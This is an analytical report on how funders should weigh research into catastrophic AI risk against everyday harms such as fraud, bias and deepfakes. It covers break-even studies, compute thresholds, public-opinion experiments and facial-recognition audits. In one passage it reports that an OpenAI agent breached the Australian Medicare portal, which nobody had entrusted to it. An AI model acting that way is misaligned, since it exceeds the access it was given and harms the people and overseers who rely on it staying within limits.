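Research on fraud becomes the better choice if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 2,500, or if research on catastrophe prevents less than 0.4% of the risk, with the other estimate unchanged. A higher estimate of one number can make up for a lower estimate of the other. For example, if the probability is 1 in 100, research on catastrophe would match research on fraud by preventing 0.04% of the risk.

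A funder also has to consider how the value of each pound changes as spending grows. Suppose each further £10 million spent on either problem prevents half as much harm as the £10 million before it. The value per pound then falls from £5 to £2.50 and £1.25 for catastrophe research, and from £2 to £1 for fraud research. A funder with £40 million should therefore give £30 million to catastrophe research and £10 million to fraud research, even though the first pound prevents more harm when spent on catastrophe research.

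Funders don't know these numbers equally well. There is no record of AI catastrophes to calibrate estimates of their probability, and nobody can directly observe a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,010. But a trial could measure how much a fraud warning reduces losses. There is no national total for discrimination, so a funder may enter zero when the correct entry is "unknown".

Expert judgement can fill some gaps. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability, which correspond roughly to the two terms in the formula. These ratings help a funder choose among those areas, but they don't measure the work's likely effect in pounds, and specialists may overrate what their own field can achieve.

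### RAND's break-even study

RAND researchers used break-even analysis to assess a $10 billion national programme of research on AI trustworthiness, safety and security. Instead of guessing the programme's benefits, they started from its cost and calculated how much it must achieve to cover that cost. The discussion site Society Speaks summarises the study in *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). The researchers tested whether the investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks and benefits and the programme's costs. A favourable result therefore means that the programme would pay for itself if the assumptions held, but does not predict that the research will work.

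Ten billion dollars is about three times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, which was about $3.3 billion according to CSIS. But it is less than a tenth of one year's private investment in AI.

Jones's figures illustrate how small a reduction in risk can justify a programme's cost. A 1% risk of death for each of about 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life, is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A $10 billion programme would cover its cost by lowering that risk from 1% to about 0.9997%. But if the risk were only one in a million, the expected loss would be $3.4 billion, and the programme would cost more than it saved even if it eliminated the risk. This calculation is illustrative and is not a RAND result.

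A $10 billion programme would have to achieve much more to cover its cost by reducing fraud. The FBI puts losses from AI-enabled scams in the United States at $893 million a year, which is probably too low. At that rate, the programme would have to prevent every such scam for 11 years. If it instead cut all the internet crime reported to the FBI by 5%, it would save about $1 billion a year and break even in roughly ten years.

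RAND's study supports concentrating on frontier models less than these sums might suggest, because a programme on AI trustworthiness could also fund research on hiring software or fraud detection. To justify concentration, RAND would have to compare a programme limited to frontier models with one of the same cost that also covered ordinary systems. A related RAND report from October 2025 examines what must be true for different ways of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to be worth their cost. Its approach could be used for this comparison if someone first estimated how much each programme would reduce harm.

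## Why not concentrate on the most capable models?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it, for what, and with what protections. They disagree with people who want to concentrate safety work on frontier models, who generally see the model itself as the source of danger.

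### Safety depends on where people use the model

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write an email telling an accountant that a deadline is close and she should open the attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the criminal never shows the chatbot. To block such requests, the developer would have to stop the chatbot from writing ordinary work emails too.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the phishing example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker may search social media for personal details, choose a target, write the email and use the stolen password. Recruiters and salespeople also look people up and write to them, so a single request rarely reveals an attack. Only the attacker's own program connects the steps. A model with access to the user's search history could better judge whether a request is malicious, but collecting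 that history would create more data for thieves to steal.

A model that refused to write anything false could still help with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask the model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context by hand.

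A model can also fail because of where it is used, even when nobody intends harm. Epic, an American company that supplies hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was very useful for identifying sepsis in past records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it. But a doctor who has prescribed them already suspects an infection, so the tool had the least evidence when doctors most needed a warning.

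The sepsis case is a reason to study AI systems after they are deployed, which few papers at AI conferences do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that researchers know very little about how criminals use AI. They want more public money for research on such questions, and they think the two sides can sensibly compromise on research funding.

### What safeguards in the model still do

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of these points but objects to the blanket title of the piece it answers. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and developers have to work out which is best in each case.

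Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias. They also accept that a model should always refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They say alignment training has made chatbots less offensive and less biased, and has made misuse harder for casual offenders. A company that runs its own model can also look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging a single request, and suspend the user.

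The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 used cheap open models and resold access. One would expect this if the leading companies' safeguards kept out casual offenders and diverted determined ones, but the pattern would look much the same if attackers simply preferred the cheapest tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour defending against phishing with email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses, browser warnings and staff training. These work against emails written by any model or by a person. Researchers could test whether the training changes what staff do. But the scanners already exist, and a hospital without one needs money or a legal duty to install it.

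Narayanan and Kapoor still support testing frontier models. They want testers to look for new kinds of attack early enough for others to prepare. They would give the job to outsiders, because a company that showed how well its own model could hack would have to admit that it had released the model anyway.

### An app that makes fake nude images

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their argument, alongside images of child abuse. They withdrew the exception for nonconsensual images after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured has agreed. A developer can still make its model refuse to generate any nude images, as many do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this trade-off worthwhile because the public loses far less than it would if chatbots refused to write emails.

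Such a refusal protects people only from the model that contains it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of people who make these images on the message board 4chan, also reviews earlier research on the models and websites they use. In outline, an app comes about like this:

| Stage | Who does it | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains an image model and publishes it with open weights | A company or research group | The developer, before release |
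| Others adapt the model to make sexual images and share the result | Users of public model-sharing sites | The sites, by removing the adapted models |
| A seller puts an adapted model behind a simple website or app | A business | Web hosts, app stores, payment companies, police |
| A customer uploads a photograph of someone | A classmate or former partner, for example | Schools, police, courts |

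The app doesn't need a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI at any stage, so those companies' filters, account suspensions and retraining don't affect it. Even if every frontier model were perfectly safe, the app would work as before. The seller doesn't need the newest image model either, because a fake can humiliate a pupil even if the whole class knows it is fake.

Refusals by the leading companies probably still prevent some images, because a teenager may give up when a mainstream chatbot refuses. But *From Celebrities to Anyone* describes the barrier to making such images as remarkably low, so anyone who keeps looking will probably find another service.

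In the same 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open-weight models added substantially to the risk of these images but little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. Their judgement on images has held up better, because Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that open-weight models can now turn published security fixes into working attacks.

For the victims, enforcement matters more than further research on models. Researchers already know how the apps work and whom they hurt. Sharing sites can delete the adapted models, police can pursue sellers, and payment companies can cut them off. A legal scholar reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell points out that their case against drastic AI regulation does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Researchers could still help by studying which measures shrink the trade and which only move it to another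 website. They could also measure how common the images are in schools, which nobody has done reliably.

### Scores that use no language model

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression, which adds up a small number of weighted facts about a person. None used a transformer, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that these fields adopt new techniques decades after their invention, partly because complex models are hard to check for safety.

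The Dutch student-grant score fits this description. It was simple enough to read directly, unlike the models with billions of parameters whose answers frontier safety researchers work hard to explain. Showing that the score was unfair required comparing the agency's selections with data on migration background.

This is changing in recruitment, where employers can now use language models to rank CVs. Older scores will stay in use for years, and each belongs to a different agency, insurer or court.

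Research on these systems also needs legislation, because a grant can pay a statistician but can't make an agency hand over its records. If legislators required organisations to keep the scores and outcomes and show them to qualified researchers, the same grant could pay for a better audit.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Governments have tried to identify risky models by their training compute. This is the total number of floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications) performed while training a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set one ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both subjected developers of models above the threshold to more reporting and closer scrutiny.

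There are good reasons to use compute as a measure. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and officials can count it more easily than other ingredients of AI, such as data quality. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) adds that cloud providers might be able to calculate it themselves, but concludes that fixed thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail.

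One objection is that no government explained why it chose a training threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. When Hooker wrote, no model in use exceeded the American threshold, and the European one affected only a handful. Among models far below either threshold, larger ones already produced more toxic text and leaked more personal data than smaller ones. Hooker infers that governments were guarding against unknown future risks and paying little attention to the models people were using.

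Systems that generate images or analyse biological data also generally need far less compute than large language models, so a single compute threshold would miss the kind of model behind the fake-image app. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

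Most importantly, developers can make a model better without much more training compute. They can clean its data, connect it to a search engine, or let it work longer on each answer. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose it trains the large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the small one with 5 × 10²⁵. The small model may be nearly as capable, but it would be below the American line and above the European one. Other developers can then adapt it for another purpose, typically with less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

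*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the cutoff could match one above it if the user used enough compute on each answer. But these gains level off unless researchers find ways to extend them, so a model as old as GPT-4 might benefit little from most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. Cohere For AI turned the essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere had a commercial interest in that advice. Hooker argues, for instance, that thresholds penalise models that cover many languages, and Cohere makes such models.

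Anthropic, a company with different interests from Hooker's, has since provided strong evidence for her main point. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

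This weakens an older defence of compute thresholds. In the GPT-4 period, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that regulators could find the most dangerous models by looking for those with the most training compute, because the best language models had always used the most. The strongest models may still use more compute than their rivals, but Kaplan's statement shows that a fixed threshold can miss models at the frontier.

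A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. If public estimates have been too high for other companies as well, these projections probably are too. But even half as many models would be a lot for regulators to examine individually.

Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can revise them. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds one tool among many and suggest combining them with tests of ability or the number of users. The EU can already classify a model as high-impact based on benchmarks, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes. Hooker would make the threshold adjust automatically. If it covered the top 5% of models each year and developers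 released 200, it would cover ten, however much compute they had used. Hooker would also use an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

These changes would help regulators choose which general-purpose models to watch, but they would not cover the childcare score, which needed hardly any compute. A more useful measure for such systems is the number of people they score. The criticism of thresholds is therefore mostly a reason to regulate uses as well as models. New York City, for example, requires audits of hiring tools. The criticism matters less for research funding, because research councils can already support studies of models of any size.

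### How quickly AI changes society

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives another reason not to concentrate on the most capable models. It compares AI with electricity, which took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI spreads at a similar pace to electricity, institutions will have time to adapt, and entrenched discrimination, lost jobs, mass surveillance and concentrated power would matter far more than AI escaping human control.

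In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements then cut that chance to almost zero. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement now could rule it out. They also reject budget calculations that rely on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating it.

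The asteroid comparison partly works against the people who make it. Astronomers could dismiss the threat from YR4 because someone had paid for the telescopes. If research can show whether catastrophic misalignment is possible, that is a strong reason to fund the research, at least until the answer is clear.

The journalist Derek Thompson discusses the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he accepts their view that jobs will change slowly but thinks AI's cyber and biological risks may justify extraordinary government action. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a slow start does not make a technology normal.

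AI may change jobs slowly, since a bank can take years to reorganise its work around new tools, but a thief can use it for attacks immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be in real danger. They still prefer strengthening those places to restricting model releases, because restrictions can delay the danger by only a few months and would need to grow harsher as training became cheaper.

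Their view of AI agents also looks less secure than it did. In 2025 they expected an unreliable system to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, which nobody had entrusted to it. The direct effects were minor, which fits their view. However, METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited ability, and that protection shrinks as models improve.

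Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now take a somewhat broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they describe alignment as one part of a portfolio and resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover, as its most neglected part. They are also founding a research organisation to gather evidence, including on whether AI could speed up its own improvement.

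Resilience requires some research, but much of its cost is routine work. Hospitals need security testing, software companies need to pay people who report flaws, and firms that make synthetic DNA need to screen their orders. A research council could fund a trial to find the best way to protect small clinics, but health departments would be responsible for protecting all of them.

### Small harms that add up

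Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether everyday harm and catastrophe are separate subjects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. In the decisive scenario, which is the usual one, a superintelligent system, perhaps one told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes control of the world's resources and leaves none for people. In the accumulative scenario, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed brings them down. Climate change builds up in a similar way, from emissions that each seem minor.

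Kasirzadeh describes the process in stages. A disturbance starts in one place and spreads through connections, as when a failed power station overloads its neighbours. It grows if other systems build on the error or feed it back. Eventually it may cross a threshold, after which the whole system changes and can't easily change back.

In the paper's main example, set in 2040, fake videos have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, AI surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts cause financial crashes and riots. People who no longer believe official information resist attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate.

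Critics may say that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that none was as closely connected as today's, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. Critics may also say that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring.

The harder problem is that nobody has demonstrated a mechanism. Each step in the 2040 story is possible, but a long chain of possible steps can still be unlikely. If it had six steps, each with an even chance of following the one before, the whole chain would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening. The odds would be higher if many chains ran at once and strengthened each other, as Kasirzadeh expects, but nobody has measured how much higher. The paper calls for simulations, warning thresholds and ways to calculate how small risks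 combine.

The story also depends on an attack on power grids, a threat that frontier safety researchers already study. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the story's reliance on hostile attackers. They worry more about companies and governments using AI to pursue their ordinary interests. They consider the resulting harms extremely serious but doubt that they would end civilisation.

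Kasirzadeh does not propose abandoning work on superintelligence. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI, equal research attention to how social harms build up, and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. For now, the case for research is stronger than the case for new rules, because regulators can't enforce a threshold that nobody has located.

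Researchers could begin by testing one step in the accumulative argument, for example by comparing Dutch neighbourhoods where the childcare authorities wrongly accused many parents with similar ones where they accused few. If residents of the first group became less willing to claim benefits or follow official advice in a later emergency, that would be evidence that one harmful system can weaken a country's response to the next crisis. If the two groups behaved alike, the argument would lose one of its more plausible steps.

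## Does attention to catastrophic risk starve research on everyday harms?

Kasirzadeh treats everyday harms as a possible route to catastrophe. Other critics of frontier safety think attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of people AI is already hurting. That claim could mean several things, any of which could be true without the others. Frightening headlines might make the public care less about discrimination or fraud. Researchers might change topics, funders might move money, or governments might drop everyday harms from their agendas.

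In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the critics' argument that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and turns legislators toward AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little support for these links, arguing, for instance, that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than fear of extinction does. They do accept some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think that useless. Uuk has a stake in the paper's conclusion as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development.

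### What the public worries about

The best test of public concern is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across subjects.

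Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how average ratings changed after participants read the extinction headlines. The last column is roughly the chance of a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many tests the researchers ran.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
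|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
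| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction and mostly did not make them less worried about anything else. Only one result fits the distraction claim, a drop of 0.42 points in May that did not recur in June. The June figures, before correction for multiple tests, imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

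The experiments are limited as evidence about research funding. Participants rated each harm separately, so a worried person could rate every harm highly, whereas a finance minister has to divide a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the harms, which is closer to a real choice, but their article focuses on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

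In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as having refuted the distraction claim altogether. The experiments can't do that, because no one in them allocated a budget or set an agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, likewise says the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

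Even people who fear catastrophe have some reason to talk about everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They support this with message tests on 1,063 people.

### Whether researchers have changed subject

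Conference papers offer little sign that frontier safety pushed out ethics research. Ethics papers kept a steady share of the total while their number nearly quadrupled. The conferences had room for both fields, since the ten that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. The share of ethics papers published at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, so ethics research did not retreat to its own venues. Some crowding out is still possible, because nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown if frontier safety had not been hiring.

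The answer depends partly on whether the same people study both catastrophic risk and everyday harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by whether the text matched safety keywords, ethics keywords or both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community.

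Other figures from Roytburg and Miller make the gap look narrower. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains joining the two communities, and they take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general structure of co-authorship networks. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. And 51% of the authors had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists, although a stray keyword may account for some of them.

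If the two groups rarely work together, frontier safety probably didn't grow mainly because fairness researchers switched fields. It could still have grown by attracting doctoral students who would otherwise have studied fairness, and a map of collaborations that pools six years of data can't show whether that happened.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, question whether catastrophic risks and everyday harms are as separate as the communities that study them. They searched two large databases of academic publications, added papers they found through influential work, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. These covered eight kinds of risk, including hostile inputs, poor monitoring, and conditions that change after training. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers, which affect ordinary systems as much as frontier ones. For example, a fraud-scoring system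 trained on officials' past decisions will also reproduce their mistakes.

This breadth comes partly from their method. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and much ordinary engineering research uses "robust". They also excluded papers tied to one narrow application, which would rule out many studies of hiring filters or benefits scores. The search ended in November 2023, just before frontier safety papers multiplied.

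Researchers who share methods also don't necessarily share concern for the people affected. Only 11% of the frontier safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Even studies of how toxicity filters hurt speakers of African American English appeared as ethics research, where fewer of the people who build such filters would see them.

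### Whether the money comes from the same place

Philanthropic funding for frontier safety has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for AI safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, though some of this money is counted more than once because the funders also give through one another. These sums are hard to reconcile with the Paris Peace Forum's estimate that American foundations gave several hundred million dollars to AI work in five years, and they weaken the argument that frontier safety is neglected.

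The main philanthropic pool for work on AI's effects on ordinary people is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar. The coalition has pledged $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* puts the first pooled grants at just over $18 million, with $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for an open call. The grants cover democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education, so only part of the money will pay for research on harm.

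Those figures show how a field's share of funding can fall even when its funding doesn't. If funding for everyday harms had stayed at $100 million a year, it would have made up 37% of the combined total of that funding and Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2024, and about 9% in 2026.

Whether frontier safety took money from research on everyday harms depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by its own estimate of their importance, and AI safety is one of about a dozen. It donates its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund exists to support the long-term survival of sentient life. If donors like these lost interest in AI, their money would more likely go to malaria nets and pandemic prevention, and probably not to audits of hiring software.

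A few funders pay for work on both catastrophic risks and everyday harms. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological and cyber threats, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and by November it had not published a list of them. Within that programme, spending more on biosecurity leaves less for studying teenagers and chatbots. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to reduce AI risks. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2026 part, $150,000, under democracy, rights and governance. That is the closest thing to a shared budget on record, and it is tiny. Nothing indicates that another applicant lost funding because of it.

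Competition is more likely over public money, since one government pays for both kinds of research. In the United States, however, the NSF cut misinformation research because of free speech and diversity policy, and it did not move the money to other grant programmes. Britain's institute dropped its promise to work on bias, but it had spent little on that work. None of the critics or defenders discussed here documents a case in which a funder moved money from everyday harms to catastrophic risk.

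Private donors can still influence how governments spend. The backers of the British institute's Alignment Project include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. An official with £10 million can build a larger programme on a subject that attracts such partners than on one that doesn't, without cutting any fairness grants.

### Agendas, summits and institutes

People who think attention to catastrophic risk distracts from everyday harms often reply that grant totals are the wrong measure, because their complaint is about who sets the terms. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors thought such talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate over regulation.

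Silva and Oduro argue that frontier developers' safety frameworks determine which tests get built, and that those tests shape what researchers can get funded and published. The frameworks set out the dangerous abilities that would oblige a developer to act. Most concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no threshold for a model that disadvantages Black applicants. The chip company Nvidia is an exception, because its framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. The claim about which tests get built is well supported, because companies do test for what their frameworks list. The claim about funding and publication is plausible but unproven, and the number of ethics papers kept growing as the frameworks spread.

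The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026, a clear case of an agenda losing everyday harms. But Bengio and colleagues kept chapters on scams and sexual deepfakes, on jobs, and on human autonomy. Roytburg and Miller had accused the 2025 edition of largely neglecting bias, but that edition did cover the subject, so their criticism fits the 2026 edition better.

Swoboda and colleagues defend AI summits' focus on catastrophic risk by comparing them to climate summits, which discuss global warming and leave litter and local air pollution to national governments. Nobody takes this to mean that diplomats don't care about clean air. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that American politicians had continued to deal with present harms. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing a bill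 about catastrophic risk. That evidence is now dated because Biden's order is no longer in force, though fear of extinction was not the reason it ended.

Britain fits the critics' account better, but only partly. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of human extinction distract them from nearer dangers. The committee meant near-term security risks, namely cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The AI Security Institute now works on much of that list, and on fraud. Bias gave way mostly to security, and a government with no interest in extinction might have made the same choice.

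### What records would settle it

Total spending can rise while crowding out happens, so the useful comparison is between funders. Suppose two research councils each spend £10 million a year on fairness. Council A opens a large call on frontier safety and Council B does not. The figures are invented:

| | Fairness grants before the call | Fairness grants three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Council A | £10 million | £11 million |
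| Council B | £10 million | £14 million |

Fairness spending grew at both councils, but by £3 million less at Council A, and that £3 million difference is the estimated effect of the call. The estimate holds only if spending at the two councils had been following the same trend beforehand and nothing else changed at only one of them, such as the appointment of a new minister.

Councils would also need to release figures on rejected proposals. If Council A kept receiving fairness applications but funded a smaller share of them, its reviewers or managers had changed their priorities. If it received fewer, researchers had applied for the new funding instead or had expected to be rejected.

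Tracking authors' careers would test the other route. Researchers could check what everyone who published mainly on fairness in 2020–2022 published in 2025, counting moves in both directions and out of the subject altogether. Roytburg and Miller's collection of papers could support much of this work, but it would miss the students who never started.

Staff records probably hold the decisive evidence on the British institute. If DSIT published how many people worked on societal impacts in each quarter since November 2023, and what they did next, outsiders could see whether anyone moved from bias research to security or whether the bias team never existed.

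## Has research on everyday harms reduced them?

Research has improved several AI products and many of the statistics about them, but there is much less evidence that it has reduced harm to people. Studies can help by giving people better tools, embarrassing companies into fixing their products, or supplying evidence for laws and court cases. Researchers working on faces, false information, deepfakes and personal data have tried all three approaches, with mixed results.

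### Naming the companies

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Like the audits with paired job applications, their test needed no access to company records. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, sorted them by skin tone, and published the error rates in *Gender Shades*:

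| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Each program was right about 88–94% of the time overall, which hid the failures. To check whether poor photographs explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the South African portraits, which had high picture quality and the widest range of skin tones. The gap remained, and every error Microsoft's program made on these portraits involved a darker-skinned woman. The paper names no funder.

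*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the programs again. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively.

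If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested those two in 2017, and they may have started further behind. But Amazon also released a new version after the second audit named it. A third audit, *Saving Face* (2020), found notably larger gaps between groups in Clarifai's gender classifier, which no one had publicly audited before, than in Microsoft's and Amazon's.

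Embarrassment therefore probably led companies to improve their products, at least on the task for which the auditors had published results. Microsoft and Amazon did better at classifying gender than at the other tasks in *Saving Face*, such as estimating age. The effect on harm is less clear. A wrong guess about gender can be insulting, but when police arrest someone because of facial recognition, they are relying on a different kind of program, which checks whether two photographs show the same person.

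### Government tests of face recognition

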